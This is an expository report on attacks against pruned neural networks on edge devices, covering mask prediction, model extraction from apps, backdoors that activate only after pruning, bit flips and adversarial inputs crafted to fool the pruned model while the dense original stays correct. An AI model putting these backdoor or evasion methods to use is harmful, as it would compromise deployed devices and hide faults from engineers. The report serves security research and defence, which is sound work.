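# Attacks that exploit the sparsity of pruned neural networks on edge devices

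## Pruning, masks and what an attacker can know

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through layers of additions and multiplications by numbers called weights. Large networks have millions or billions of weights, and many contribute little to the result. Pruning sets those weights to zero, or removes whole units of the network, so that the model needs less memory and computation. Developers prune models largely to run them on edge devices, which are phones, cameras, robots and other machines that run a model themselves instead of sending data to a server. The network before pruning is called the dense model, and the version that runs on the device is the pruned model. Sparsity is the share of weights that are zero, so a model at 90% sparsity keeps one weight in ten.

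A developer usually checks that the pruned model is about as accurate as the dense one. Two equally accurate models can still disagree on particular inputs, and an attacker can look for that disagreement or create it. To do so, the attacker needs to know or guess which weights are kept. The mask is an array that records this, with a 1 for every weight kept and a 0 for every weight removed. "Mask-aware attack" is a descriptive label for any attack designed using knowledge or a prediction of the mask. The field has no settled term. *Silent Until Sparse* (Guo, Brau and colleagues, 2026) describes its attack as "compression-activated", and *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) uses "pruning-activated", but neither phrase covers attacks on a model that is already pruned.

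### Why edge devices run pruned models

*Deep Compression* (Han, Mao and Dally, 2015) made the classic case for pruning. At the time, size and energy use kept large networks off phones. AlexNet, an image classifier with 61 million weights, took up 240 megabytes, and the App Store would not deliver apps above 100 megabytes without a Wi-Fi connection. On a 45-nanometre chip, adding two 32-bit numbers uses 0.9 picojoules, while fetching one from main memory uses 640. A network with a billion connections, running at 20 frames a second, would need 12.8 watts just for those fetches, well beyond what a phone can supply. Fetching a number from the small memory on the chip uses only 5 picojoules, so shrinking a model enough to fit there saves most of that energy.

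They trained the network as usual, deleted every weight with a magnitude below a threshold, and retrained what was left. AlexNet kept 11% of its weights and VGG-16, a larger image classifier, kept 7.5%. Two further steps stored the remaining weights in fewer bits, which reduced AlexNet to 6.9 megabytes without changing the number of errors it made. The share of weights removed varied widely between layers. AlexNet's first layer kept 84% of its weights, while its largest kept 9%.

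Developers often prune a model or quantize it (store each weight in fewer bits) when they package it for a mobile device, according to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI that runs on phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence for edge devices generally, in which developers train a model elsewhere, perhaps on a large server, and compress it afterwards. Three different parties can therefore train, compress and run a model, and each handover is a chance to tamper with it.

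### The formula, and a row of four weights

Write W for the weights of the dense model, x for an input and f(x; W) for the output. The mask M has the same shape as W. The pruned model is then

f(x; M ⊙ W),

where ⊙ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry. A weight under a 1 stays as it was and a weight under a 0 becomes 0. Guo and colleagues, whose notation this is, allow the mask to depend on the weights, M = 𝓜(W), where 𝓜 stands for the pruning rule. Under such a rule, anyone who has the weights and knows the rule can work out the mask.

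Magnitude pruning is the simplest rule in wide use. It keeps the weights with the largest absolute values. Take one row of four weights:

(0.9, −0.3, 0.6, −0.4)

Suppose the rule must keep two of the four weights. Their magnitudes are 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4, so the first and third stay. The mask is (1, 0, 1, 0) and the pruned row is (0.9, 0, 0.6, 0).

Multiplying each version by the input (1, 1, 1, 1) and adding up gives 0.8 for the dense row and 1.5 for the pruned row, because the two missing weights had contributed −0.7. The input (0, 1, 0, 1) gives −0.7 in the dense row and 0 in the pruned one, where changes to the second and fourth entries no longer have any effect. Over a whole network, such differences often do little harm, at least after retraining. AlexNet, for example, could lose nine tenths of its weights without losing accuracy. But this was observed in networks that nobody had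 tampered with, and an attacker who chooses the weights or the inputs can try to make the differences add up.

### Where the zeros fall, and which hardware gains

Pruning methods differ in where they allow zeros. Unstructured pruning evaluates each weight separately. For example, if a whole layer shares a threshold of 0.35, the row above loses only its −0.3, giving the mask (1, 0, 1, 1), while the next row may lose all its weights. Egashira and colleagues note that unstructured pruning can reach high sparsity with little loss of accuracy, generally without retraining. The usual sparsity target without retraining is 50%.

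The drawback of unstructured pruning is that it often shrinks the parameter count without making the model run faster, as Guo and colleagues explain. Graphics processors (GPUs) are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers in parallel, and scattered zeros break up the blocks and make memory access irregular. Han and colleagues did measure speedups of three to four times on ordinary processors and GPUs, though these were for single layers of heavily compressed networks. Engineers have also built special accelerators that skip scattered zeros.

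Structured pruning removes whole blocks, such as all the weights that feed one unit. It would keep or remove the example row as a whole. The result is a smaller dense network, which runs faster without special handling. This usually causes a larger drop in accuracy, or requires a lot of retraining to recover the lost accuracy.

The 2:4 sparsity pattern falls between the two. It divides each row into groups of four consecutive weights and keeps the two with the largest magnitudes in each group, which fixes sparsity at 50%. The example row is one such group, so 2:4 pruning produces the mask (1, 0, 1, 0) worked out above. If a row's length is not a multiple of four, the method pads the row with zeros. For convolutional layers, which are common in image models, it first flattens the weight blocks into rows. Some tools also reorder the columns before pruning so that fewer large weights end up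 in the same group.

Guo and colleagues state the rule as an inequality in which the largest magnitude among the removed weights in each group may not exceed the group's median magnitude. In the example, the largest removed magnitude is 0.4, and the median of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 is 0.5. With 0.9 and 0.6 held fixed, the second and fourth weights could take any values strictly between −0.6 and 0.6 and the mask would still be (1, 0, 1, 0), so pruning would remove any effect those two weights had in the dense model.

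*NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin Series* (Karumbunathan, 2022), NVIDIA's technical brief for a module used in robots and other autonomous machines, documents hardware support for 2:4 sparsity, which allows two nonzero weights in every four. The module's Tensor cores, circuits for matrix multiplication, skip the zeros and double their throughput. NVIDIA's advertised speed for the larger Orin module, 275 trillion operations per second, depends on this feature. That speed is the sum of up to 170 trillion from the Tensor cores and up to 105 trillion from two separate deep learning accelerators, and both figures assume sparse weights.

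According to *NVIDIA Jetson Thor Series* (Pathak, 2025), the newer Jetson Thor also supports structured sparsity natively, with a gain of up to two times. In 4-bit arithmetic, it is rated at 2,070 trillion operations per second with sparse weights and 1,035 trillion with dense ones. NVIDIA uses the sparse figure when it compares its developer kits. Thor can also compress data in its cache, which helps with scattered zeros too, but this only speeds up data movement and doesn't reduce the arithmetic.

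These are peak rates for matrix multiplication, and a whole application will gain less. Some edge devices gain nothing. Huang and colleagues distinguish phone accelerators whose performance depends on zeros from others where zeros make no difference. Owners still have an incentive to prune, because running a dense model on a Jetson module leaves up to half of the advertised speed unused. Common software such as PyTorch will apply the 2:4 rule to any model the owner has downloaded.

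### How a device stores the survivors

Pruning saves memory only if the device does not store the zeros. The pruned example row can be stored as two lists, the values (0.9, 0.6) and their positions (0, 2), counting from zero. A coordinate list extends this to a whole matrix by storing a row number and a column number with each surviving weight. The compressed-row format also stores the values and their column numbers, row by row, but replaces the row numbers with a running count of values that marks where each row ends.

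Han and colleagues note that the compressed row format takes 2*a* + *n* + 1 numbers, where *a* is the number of surviving weights and *n* is the number of rows. At 50% sparsity, 2*a* equals the number of weights in the dense matrix, so the format saves nothing unless positions take fewer bits than values. Han and colleagues reduced the bits per position by storing the gap between consecutive surviving weights instead of the full position, and they inserted a filler zero wherever a gap was too long for its few bits. Positions are easier to store compactly with 2:4 sparsity, since a position within a group of four fits into two bits.

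Even so, positions take up a good part of the compressed model. In AlexNet after pruning and quantization, each surviving weight needed an average of 5.4 bits for its value and 4 for its position. The developer can't discard the mask after compression because the device needs it on every run, so it stays in memory beside the weights.

### Why the mask is rarely secret

An attacker can get the mask by calculating it or by copying it. Calculation works for anyone who has the dense weights, because the standard pruning rules are public. Magnitude pruning requires only the weights and the target sparsity. Two popular rules for language models, Wanda and SparseGPT, also use the model's response to sample data, and an attacker will not know which samples the user picked. But Egashira and colleagues found that scores from the different rules correlate strongly, so an attacker can calculate one set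 and use it against all of them. In many of their cases, the user's pruning removed more than 99% of the weights they had marked beforehand. They had marked only the 1% to 5% of weights most likely to be pruned, so the figure does not mean that they could predict 99% of the mask, but those weights are enough for an attacker who needs only a few reliable zeros.

Anyone who can access the model file can copy it. The main field study, *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone. Its first tool unpacked each app, looked for model files and tested whether their bytes were random enough to suggest encryption. In 602 of these 1,468 apps (41%), the models were unprotected.

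For encrypted models, a second tool ran the app and searched the phone's memory for the decrypted model. This worked for 66% of the protected apps. Vendors also sell the same model to many customers, and 18 distinct models that the researchers extracted appeared in 347 apps. The researchers kept both tools simple to imitate an attacker with some knowledge but no great skill, and they regard their numbers as a lower bound. The weakness they exploited is hard to remove because an ordinary phone processor has to decrypt a model before running it.

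The study is more than six years old and covers one operating system, but later work broadly supports it, with some qualifications. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a review of model extraction, tested published tools on real models. It found that some performed worse than their papers had reported, and it could not reproduce others. Huang and colleagues consider extraction "far from trivial" where developers use their own encryption or unusual software. For language models on phones, *TZ-LLM* (2025) describes the same exposure through memory and proposes running the model inside TrustZone, a part of Arm processors that the hardware isolates from ordinary apps. Together, this work suggests that a determined attacker can copy many models from devices, though by no means all, and that a developer who relies on file encryption alone should assume that an attacker can copy the model.

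An attacker who copies a pruned model can read its mask directly, because the mask is the set of positions where the weights are not zero. The attacker cannot recover the weights that pruning removed. For example, (0.9, 0, 0.6, 0) does not show that the second weight used to be −0.3. Comparing the pruned model with the dense one therefore requires a copy of the dense model, which is often public because app developers widely reuse published models. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier attack that identified the public models from which apps' models were derived, used them to build inputs, and fooled 38 of 53 Android apps of this type. An attacker who cannot read the stored model can instead try to recover it from the pattern of traffic between processor and memory, but this is harder.

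### Four positions for an attacker

Huang and colleagues sort attackers on phones by what they can reach: the inputs, the stored model or the running computation. For pruned models, it is useful to add the people who handle the model before it arrives on the device, which gives four positions.

An attacker may supply the dense model, typically through a public hub such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model or download one and prune it. The supplier can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. In older backdoors, the condition is a trigger in the input, such as a small white patch in a photograph that makes an image classifier answer "boat". A supplier who understands pruning can add a second condition, so that the trigger works only after the user has pruned the model. This attacker fully controls the dense weights W but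 not what the user does with them, and so must guess the user's pruning rule, sparsity and sample data. A security check at the hub can miss the backdoor because it examines the model before pruning.

Someone else may do the pruning, such as a contractor who compresses a client's model for a particular chip. A malicious contractor doesn't need to predict the mask M, because the contractor chooses it. The contractor can change the model's behaviour just by choosing which weights to delete, even if every surviving weight keeps its original value. However, the client can compare the pruned model with a dense original that the contractor never altered, whereas a user who downloads a malicious supplier's model has only a dense version that the supplier has already tampered with. To avoid detection, the contractor must therefore produce a pruned model that passes whatever comparison the client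 makes.

A third attacker holds the device or shares its memory. In the easy case, a customer takes apart a copy of an app on their own phone, reads the mask and uses it to prepare an attack on other people's phones. Huang and colleagues say this kind of access is often the more practical one, since developers ship the model to every user. Interfering with a model while it runs on somebody else's device is much harder, but some attacks assume the attacker can do it. A bit-flip attack changes single bits of a model in memory and can do so without permission to write to the model. One way is rowhammer, which reads one row of memory cells so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows change. In a pruned model, the attacker can target bits that encode weights or bits that encode positions.

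The fourth attacker only sends inputs. These are adversarial inputs, ordinary inputs changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model gets them wrong. For images, the limit is often a maximum change per pixel. This attacker may never see the pruned model, but can start from a public dense model and a predicted mask, or train a substitute on the real model's outputs.

On a phone, sending inputs can be the least realistic position for an attacker, even though it sounds like the weakest. Huang and colleagues call control over the input a strong assumption there because the owner decides where to point the camera. The assumption is more plausible for a device that watches a public place, where an attacker can put a marked object in front of the lens. Defences are scarce in either setting. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 studies of attacks and defences for on-device models and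 found that roughly a third of the attack papers covered adversarial inputs, but none of the defence papers addressed them.

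## How pruned networks stand up to ordinary adversarial inputs

The simplest attack on a pruned model ignores the mask and uses the same adversarial inputs that threaten any network. If pruning alone made networks fragile to these inputs, an attacker would have little reason to study the mask, so this report covers them before mask-aware attacks.

A single row of weights is enough to show that pruning can work either way. Treat the row as a classifier that computes the score w·x, the sum of each weight times its input entry, and answers "yes" when the score is positive and "no" when it is negative. Suppose the attacker may change every entry of x by at most ε, which is called a max-norm limit. The most damaging change moves each entry by the full ε in whichever direction pushes the score towards zero. This shifts the score by ε times the sum of the weights' magnitudes, written ‖w‖₁. The answer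 flips once the shift exceeds the size of the score, so the distance from x to an error is

|w·x| / ‖w‖₁.

The dense row from the previous section, (0.9, −0.3, 0.6, −0.4), has ‖w‖₁ = 2.2, and the pruned row, (0.9, 0, 0.6, 0), has ‖w‖₁ = 1.5. The distance to an error is the score divided by ‖w‖₁. On the input (1, 0, 1, −1), the dense row scores 1.9 and the pruned row 1.5, so pruning increases the distance from 0.86 to 1.0 and makes the attack harder. On the input (1, −1, 0, −1), the scores are 1.6 and 0.9, so pruning reduces the distance from 0.73 to 0.6 and makes the attack easier.

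Deleting the two weights cuts ‖w‖₁ by 32% whatever the input. The distance grows if the score falls by less than 32% and shrinks if it falls by more. The score fell by 21% on (1, 0, 1, −1), so the distance grew, and by 44% on (1, −1, 0, −1), so the distance shrank. Magnitude pruning ignores how much the score on a given input depends on each weight. A real network also has many layers, and retraining changes the remaining weights, so experiments are needed to find out whether pruning increases or decreases the distance.

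### Early experiments, and inputs that transfer

*Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reported a limited benefit from pruning. *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning* (O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2022) summarises this early work as showing that pruned models may gain robustness up to a certain sparsity, after which their accuracy drops substantially on both ordinary and adversarial inputs.

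Jordão and Pedrini (2021) also found that pruning helped, even in networks that had not been trained to resist attacks. But they tested their models only with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a test that Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, consider potentially unreliable. FGSM works like the attack on the row above. It calculates whether raising each pixel would raise or lower the loss, the measure of error used in training, then moves every pixel by the full allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss. On a linear score, no attack within the same limit can do better than this one step. A deep network is not linear, so the step often misses images within the limit that the network would misclassify. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is stronger because it takes many small steps, recalculates the direction each time and brings the image back within the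 limit whenever a step takes it outside.

*To Compress or Not to Compress* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) examines whether an adversarial input made on one version of a network also fools another version. An attacker might make inputs on a public dense model and use them against the pruned models that firms derive from it. Or the attacker might buy a device, make inputs on its pruned model and use them against the dense original, which the firm keeps private. The paper's example is an intelligence agency that buys a consumer CCTV camera to learn how to defeat government products built on the same dense model.

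Zhao and colleagues tested two small image classifiers. LeNet5 has 431,000 weights and reads handwritten digits with 99.36% accuracy. CifarNet has 1.3 million weights and reaches 85.93% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They pruned each network to a range of sparsities, retrained it for at least 300 passes through the data, and attacked it with two iterative forms of the fast gradient method and with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. They chose attacks that transfer poorly between networks to get a lower bound on transfer. They also trained two copies of each network from different random starting points. Only 7% of DeepFool's inputs transferred from one LeNet5 to the other, and 60% transferred between the two CifarNets.

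At low and moderate sparsity, adversarial inputs made on either the dense or the pruned model transferred to the other. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because pruning preserves most of a network's learned features. Inputs made on the dense model were slightly less effective against the pruned model near the sparsity where its ordinary accuracy began to fall. At higher sparsity, this protection disappeared as accuracy fell further.

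Zhao and colleagues contradict themselves about inputs made on heavily pruned models, calling them ineffective against the dense network in their evaluation but effective in their conclusion. The evaluation is more likely to be right, since it refers to specific curves in the graphs. The question matters little in practice because few developers would ship a model that had lost so much accuracy. A bigger limitation is that they ran each attack on each network at one chosen setting and compared only relative effects. Unlike later attackers, they also did not design inputs to exploit the differences between the two models. Their main finding still holds as a warning that pruning alone is not enough to protect a device from attacks developed on the public model its network came from.

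O'Brien Weiss and colleagues tried to create that separation on purpose. Their method, greedy adversarial pruning, makes adversarial inputs on the dense network, measures how the loss on those inputs responds to each weight, and deletes the weights whose increase would raise the loss most. These are often large weights that magnitude pruning would keep. The rule is crude because it ignores the sign of the weight. Deleting a negative weight increases it to zero, which by the same measure should raise the loss on those inputs. The method relies partly on 40 rounds of retraining to repair the network afterwards.

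The researchers compared greedy adversarial pruning with five conventional methods on four network designs trained on CIFAR-10, at sparsities from 50% to about 97%. They used a ten-step PGD attack with a limit of 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. When applied across the whole network, greedy adversarial pruning produced models that resisted inputs made on the dense network at every sparsity. Their accuracy on these inputs was never far below their accuracy on clean test images. Against inputs made on the pruned model itself, no method kept accuracy high enough to count as a defence, and higher sparsity had no consistent effect. When the researchers applied their pruning rule to each layer separately, most of the resulting models failed to learn the task.

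The resistance to transferred inputs is therefore real but limited, because an attacker who buys the device can use the model on it to make new inputs. The test also used adversarial versions of training images, the same data that had guided the pruning, so it shows that a developer can remove known errors but is weaker evidence about new ones.

### Choosing the mask for the worst case

Greedy adversarial pruning uses adversarial inputs generated on the dense model, which become outdated once the pruning mask changes the network. Piras and colleagues use the term "adversarial pruning" for methods designed to keep a network robust while making it sparse, usually by generating new adversarial inputs as the network changes. Most of these methods extend adversarial training, the standard defence, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to classify the resulting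 inputs correctly.

In the notation of the previous section, with L for the loss, δᵢ for the change to training input xᵢ and yᵢ for its correct label, the aim is to find

min over M and W of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; M ⊙ W), yᵢ),

where no entry of δᵢ may exceed ε and the mask M may contain at most k ones. The inner maximum is the attacker's best move against the pruned model. The outer minimum is the developer's choice of mask and weights in response.

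In the example row, magnitude pruning chose the mask (1, 0, 1, 0), which gave distances to error of 1.0 and 0.6 on the two inputs. The mask (1, 0, 0, 1) keeps the weights 0.9 and −0.4. It gives scores of 1.3 on both inputs and a ‖w‖₁ of 1.3, so both distances are 1.0. Keeping the −0.4 and deleting the larger 0.6 therefore raises the worst-case distance from 0.6 to 1.0.

There are only six ways to keep two of four weights, but the number of ways to keep a hundred of a thousand has 140 digits, so every method needs a shortcut. Two of the best-known methods, HYDRA and HARP, give each weight an adjustable importance score and keep the k weights with the highest scores. They attack the resulting model, calculate how the loss would change if each score rose, and adjust the scores while leaving the weights alone. The step from scores to a mask of zeros and ones is a jump with no useful slope, so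 the calculation treats it as a straight line. Once the mask has settled, the developer fine-tunes the surviving weights on adversarial inputs.

Piras and colleagues reviewed more than 50 papers and found 26 methods of this kind, which they classified by when and how each prunes. Fifteen methods prune after training, as HYDRA and HARP do. Six search for a promising mask, then train the sparse network from scratch. The other five prune during training and may bring deleted weights back, as FlyingBird does.

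Twenty-one of the pruning methods can delete individual weights and thirteen can delete whole structures, with some offering both. Eleven impose the same sparsity on every layer, while fifteen set a target for the whole network and let sparsity vary between layers. Methods often use an importance score to choose which weights to delete, but some use magnitude, and others shrink unimportant weights during training so that magnitude pruning does less damage afterwards.

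Pruning a network while keeping it robust to adversarial inputs is harder than ordinary pruning. A robust network must correctly classify every slightly altered version of an image, which requires a more complicated boundary between classes, and pruning leaves fewer weights to represent that boundary.

### Re-testing the methods with a stronger attack

The original papers do not give a reliable ranking of these methods. Only slightly more than a third used AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that sets its own parameters and usually finds more errors than PGD alone. Those that did often ran it on only a few models and relied on PGD for the rest. Three papers ran PGD for fewer than ten steps, which may be too few to find the errors. Nearly all reported robustness at a single perturbation limit, and few checked whether an elaborate pruning rule did better than deleting the smallest weights.

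Piras and colleagues therefore reran the available code under common conditions. Of the eleven methods with usable implementations, ten could delete individual weights and four could delete whole filters, the weight blocks of a convolutional layer. They pruned two networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They used sparsities of 90%, 95% and 99% for individual weights and 50%, 75% and 90% for filters, for a planned total of 168 models. They attacked the models with AutoAttack at a limit of 8/255 on the whole test set and reported robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack.

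In the re-test on CIFAR-10, two methods, MAD and RST, fell about 5 and 15 percentage points short of their published results, and some methods failed to train on the house-number dataset. Piras and colleagues therefore base their conclusions mainly on CIFAR-10. The table gives their results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 when the methods delete individual weights, along with the dense starting model where there was one.

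| Method | Dense (%) | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.5 | 45.4 | 45.7 | 45.5 |
| FlyingBird | – | 46.5 | 46.1 | 42.0 |
| HYDRA | 46.9 | 43.3 | 42.5 | 38.8 |
| RADMM | 44.4 | 43.7 | 42.6 | 37.2 |
| PwoA | 49.5 | 45.4 | 41.3 | 29.0 |
| Magnitude pruning | – | 39.7 | 37.6 | 30.0 |
| Magnitude pruning with LAMP | – | 42.2 | 39.9 | 37.0 |

HARP lost about four points by 90% sparsity and almost nothing more between 90% and 99%. PwoA, which trains the pruned model to imitate a robust dense one, started from the same dense model and matched HARP at 90%, but fell far behind by 99%. On CIFAR-10, only HARP and FlyingBird stayed above 40% at 99% sparsity, and they did so on both networks.

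Piras and colleagues suspect that these two did well because they look for the best sparsity for each layer. The last row of the table supports this idea. LAMP is a formula that sets a different sparsity for each layer and takes little compute. Adding it to magnitude pruning raised robust accuracy at 99% sparsity by seven points, enough to beat five of the ten specialised methods, including PwoA. Some of the benefit that researchers credit to elaborate pruning rules may therefore come simply from removing fewer weights from the layers where losing them does the most harm.

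Removing whole filters usually did more harm than removing the same share of individual weights. At 90% sparsity, HARP's ResNet18 scored 41.6% with filter pruning and 45.4% with weight pruning, while PwoA's scored 28.6% and 45.4%. TwinRep, a method that shrinks weights during training, was the exception and did slightly better with filter pruning. This matters for edge devices because removing whole structures is the surest way to make a model faster on standard hardware, as described in the previous section.

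Pruning did not always reduce robustness. At 90% sparsity, HYDRA's VGG16 gained a point of accuracy on adversarial CIFAR-10 inputs over its dense starting model. On the house-number images, the adversarial accuracy of HARP's ResNet18 rose from 42.1% to 45.4% at 90% sparsity, then dropped to 34.4% at 99%. Both networks went through adversarial training before and after pruning, so these gains do not show that pruning would protect a network trained without adversarial training.

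The choice of attack also changed the results, sometimes by more than the choice of pruning method did. Whenever Piras and colleagues could compare a published PGD result with their own AutoAttack result, the published one was higher, by 1.7 to 6.4 points. TwinRep at 90% sparsity, for example, scored 49.3% under PGD and 42.9% under AutoAttack. Differences in training may explain part of this gap. The ranking of the three best methods also depended on how much the attack was allowed to change the input. HARP was the most robust for small changes and HYDRA for large ones, while FlyingBird typically led only in a narrow range around 8/255, the limit that most papers use.

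More recent claims that pruning helps need the same scrutiny. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) removes weights whose usefulness depends on the style of an image, such as photograph or sketch. Its models at 80% sparsity beat dense ones at nearly every attack strength on two datasets. However, the attacks were FGSM and PGD, and the suggested explanation, that adversarial inputs exploit the same style-sensitive weights, is a hypothesis. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), cites earlier image classifiers that outperformed their dense originals on adversarial inputs after losing about 96% of their weights. Some other networks collapse at far lower sparsity, so no single level is safe for all networks.

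### Weights concentrated in a few units

Developers often prepare a network for structured pruning by training it so that its weights are concentrated in a few units and the others are easy to remove. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) argue that this training makes a network easier to fool, even before pruning.

In a layer with two units, each with the weights (1, 1), an attacker who can move every input by ε can shift either unit's output by 2ε. The squares of the four weights add up to 4. If one unit holds that whole total, with weights of about (1.41, 1.41), and the other unit's weights are zero, the layer is half empty and easy to prune, but the attacker can shift the remaining unit's output by 2.83ε. The largest shift in any single output passed to the next layer is therefore about 40% larger than before.

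Barsbey and colleagues prove an upper limit on this amplification for a whole network. For a given overall size of the weights, the limit rises as fewer units dominate a layer and as the dominant units become more unequal. They prove a similar result for layers dominated by a few directions that combine many units. An upper limit shows only how large the amplification could be, so the evidence that this dominance reduces robustness comes mostly from their experiments. In a small network with two hidden layers, the correlation between the limit and the measured loss of robustness was 0.947.

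In larger image models, robust accuracy fell as training pushed the models to concentrate their weights more. These models included convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Adversarial training raised robustness overall but did not remove the effect. Concentrated networks were also more vulnerable to universal adversarial inputs, in which one fixed change fools a model on many different images. Simply making the weights larger did not increase this vulnerability, which supports the claim that concentration creates a few weak directions shared by all inputs.

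Setting a weight to zero can never increase the sum of magnitudes in its row, so pruning by itself cannot raise the amplification in the example. The risk comes from training that increases the magnitudes of the remaining weights, and retraining after pruning can do this too. When Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned pruned models, robust accuracy deteriorated much faster than ordinary accuracy, so a developer who tests only ordinary accuracy after retraining would miss the loss of robustness.

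Barsbey and colleagues also compared two ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary adversarial training and one trained to concentrate its weights. Before pruning, the ordinary network was more robust. As they removed more filters, it broke down, while the concentrated network held up considerably better. But at every level of pruning, the concentrated network was less robust than the ordinary one had been before pruning. Concentrating the weights is therefore worthwhile only for a developer who has to remove many units. Barsbey and colleagues recommend combining moderate pruning with other forms of compression, such as quantization.

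Their review of earlier work also mentions a 2025 study by Feng and colleagues, who found that moderate sparsity can improve robustness, while excessive sparsity makes networks fragile again because they amplify some directions far more than others. This finding resembles the pattern reported in 2018 and adds a proposed mechanism.

### Sharpness-aware training

Some recent methods try to find masks that do not depend on small differences between weights. Importance scores can create this dependence. If two weights score 0.501 and 0.500 and only one can stay, a tiny adjustment changes which one is kept, and many such swaps at once can change the model a great deal. Researchers call a solution sharp if small adjustments to it raise the loss steeply, and flat if they do not.

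Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, apply this idea to the scores in HYDRA and HARP. At each step, their method first nudges the scores in the direction that most increases the loss on adversarial inputs. It then updates the scores using the loss at that nudged point and undoes the nudge. If s stands for the scores, z for the nudge and M(s, k) for the mask that keeps the k highest scores, the aim is to find

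min over s of max over z of L̂(M(s + z, k) ⊙ W),

where L̂ is the loss on adversarial inputs and z may be only a small fraction of the size of s in each layer.

On CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at 8/255, the method raised HARP's robust accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points across three networks and four sparsities from 80% to 99%. It also improved HYDRA in all but one case. On the house-number dataset, the results were too erratic to support the paper's claim of consistent improvement. One network gained 11 points of robust accuracy and lost 7 points of ordinary accuracy at 99% sparsity, but lost 5 points of robust accuracy at 95%.

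Even the steady gains are small compared with the variation between studies. In the 2024 benchmark by Piras and colleagues, HARP on ResNet18 and CIFAR-10 scores 45.4% at 90% sparsity and 45.5% at 99%. In the 2025 experiments, unmodified HARP scores 49.5% and 42.2% under the same attack and limit. Two runs of one method can therefore differ by three or four points in either direction, so a one-point advantage means little unless everything else is the same.

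The 2025 experiments also separate the effect of the mask from the effect of retraining. Piras and colleagues measured robust accuracy right after pruning and again after fine-tuning on adversarial inputs. With HARP, fine-tuning made almost no difference for ResNet18 at 90% sparsity, but it raised robust accuracy from 24.2% to 41.4% for VGG16 at 99%. With the sharpness-aware mask, the same VGG16 network started at 36.4% and ended at 42.0%. The better mask therefore helped most before fine-tuning, which removed most of its advantage. A device owner who prunes a downloaded model without retraining it, as the standard tools allow, misses any robustness that fine-tuning would restore.

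He and Chen (2026), in *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization*, also train masks to be flat, but against natural changes such as a different facial expression. Their method, C-SAM, gives each weight a mask value between 0 and 1 and adds random noise to these values during training. It penalises the network if two noisy masks lead to different predictions, and also if a changed image moves the predictions by more than half the gap between the probabilities of the top two classes. For example, if a model gives 0.7 to the right answer and 0.2 to the runner-up, a change that moves every probability by less than 0.25 cannot alter the answer. At the end, C-SAM turns the mask into zeros and ones and fine-tunes the network.

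He and Chen tested models on 100 images per dataset. A model passed on an image if they estimated at least a 99.9% probability that it would classify an altered version correctly. On photographs of faces, a ResNet-18 trained with C-SAM and with half its weights removed passed on 74 images, compared with 54 after magnitude pruning and 66 for a dense model. A GoogLeNet trained and pruned the same way passed on 49, compared with 7 after magnitude pruning and 22 for a dense model. But on CIFAR-10 images with common defects such as noise, the pruned C-SAM ResNet-18 did worse than the dense one, passing on 60 images compared with 80.

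These scores measure resistance to random natural changes, whereas an attacker searches for the worst change available. The two kinds of robustness can conflict. In the same test on faces, an adversarially trained dense ResNet-18 passed for only 12 images, compared with 66 for the one with ordinary training.

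## Inputs that fool the pruned model and leave the original correct

The standard adversarial inputs in the previous section often fool both a dense model and its pruned copies, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023) also reports. This is a drawback for an attacker who wants to go unnoticed. Suppose a customer reports that a camera misread an image, and an engineer at the model's supplier runs the image through the dense original on a server. If the original also gets it wrong, the engineer has found a bad input and can start working on a fix. If the original gets it right, the image seems fine and the attack can continue.

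*A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani et al., 2022) explains why an engineer would check only the original model. Facebook estimated that its models ran on more than 2,000 kinds of chip, in tens of thousands of phone and tablet designs. A company on that scale may need thousands of adapted versions of each model, and some devices will still be running old versions. All these versions are about as accurate as the original, so operators typically validate and debug only the original. To find out which devices an input affects, they might have to recreate every version and test the input on each.

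### Where the two models differ

For a single row of weights, the difference between the dense score and the pruned score is

w·x − (M ⊙ w)·x = ((1 − M) ⊙ w)·x.

The difference between a row's original and pruned outputs is what the deleted weights contributed. In the example row, (0.9, −0.3, 0.6, −0.4), pruning deletes −0.3 and −0.4, so only the second and fourth entries of the input affect the difference.

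For the input (0.3, −0.3, 0, −0.3), the dense row scores 0.48 and the pruned row 0.27, so the answer is "yes" for both. Subtracting 0.2 from every entry gives (0.1, −0.5, −0.2, −0.5). The dense score falls to 0.32 and the pruned score to −0.03, so only the pruned row's answer changes.

Lowering the first and third entries reduces both scores by 0.3, which is enough to flip the pruned row. Lowering the second and fourth entries doesn't change the pruned score, but it adds 0.14 to the dense score because the dense weights there are negative. An attacker who knows the mask can therefore use the entries whose weights were pruned to keep the dense row correct. If the attacker lowers all four entries by the same amount, the dense row stays correct until that amount reaches 0.6, compared with 0.32 if the attacker lowers only the first and third.

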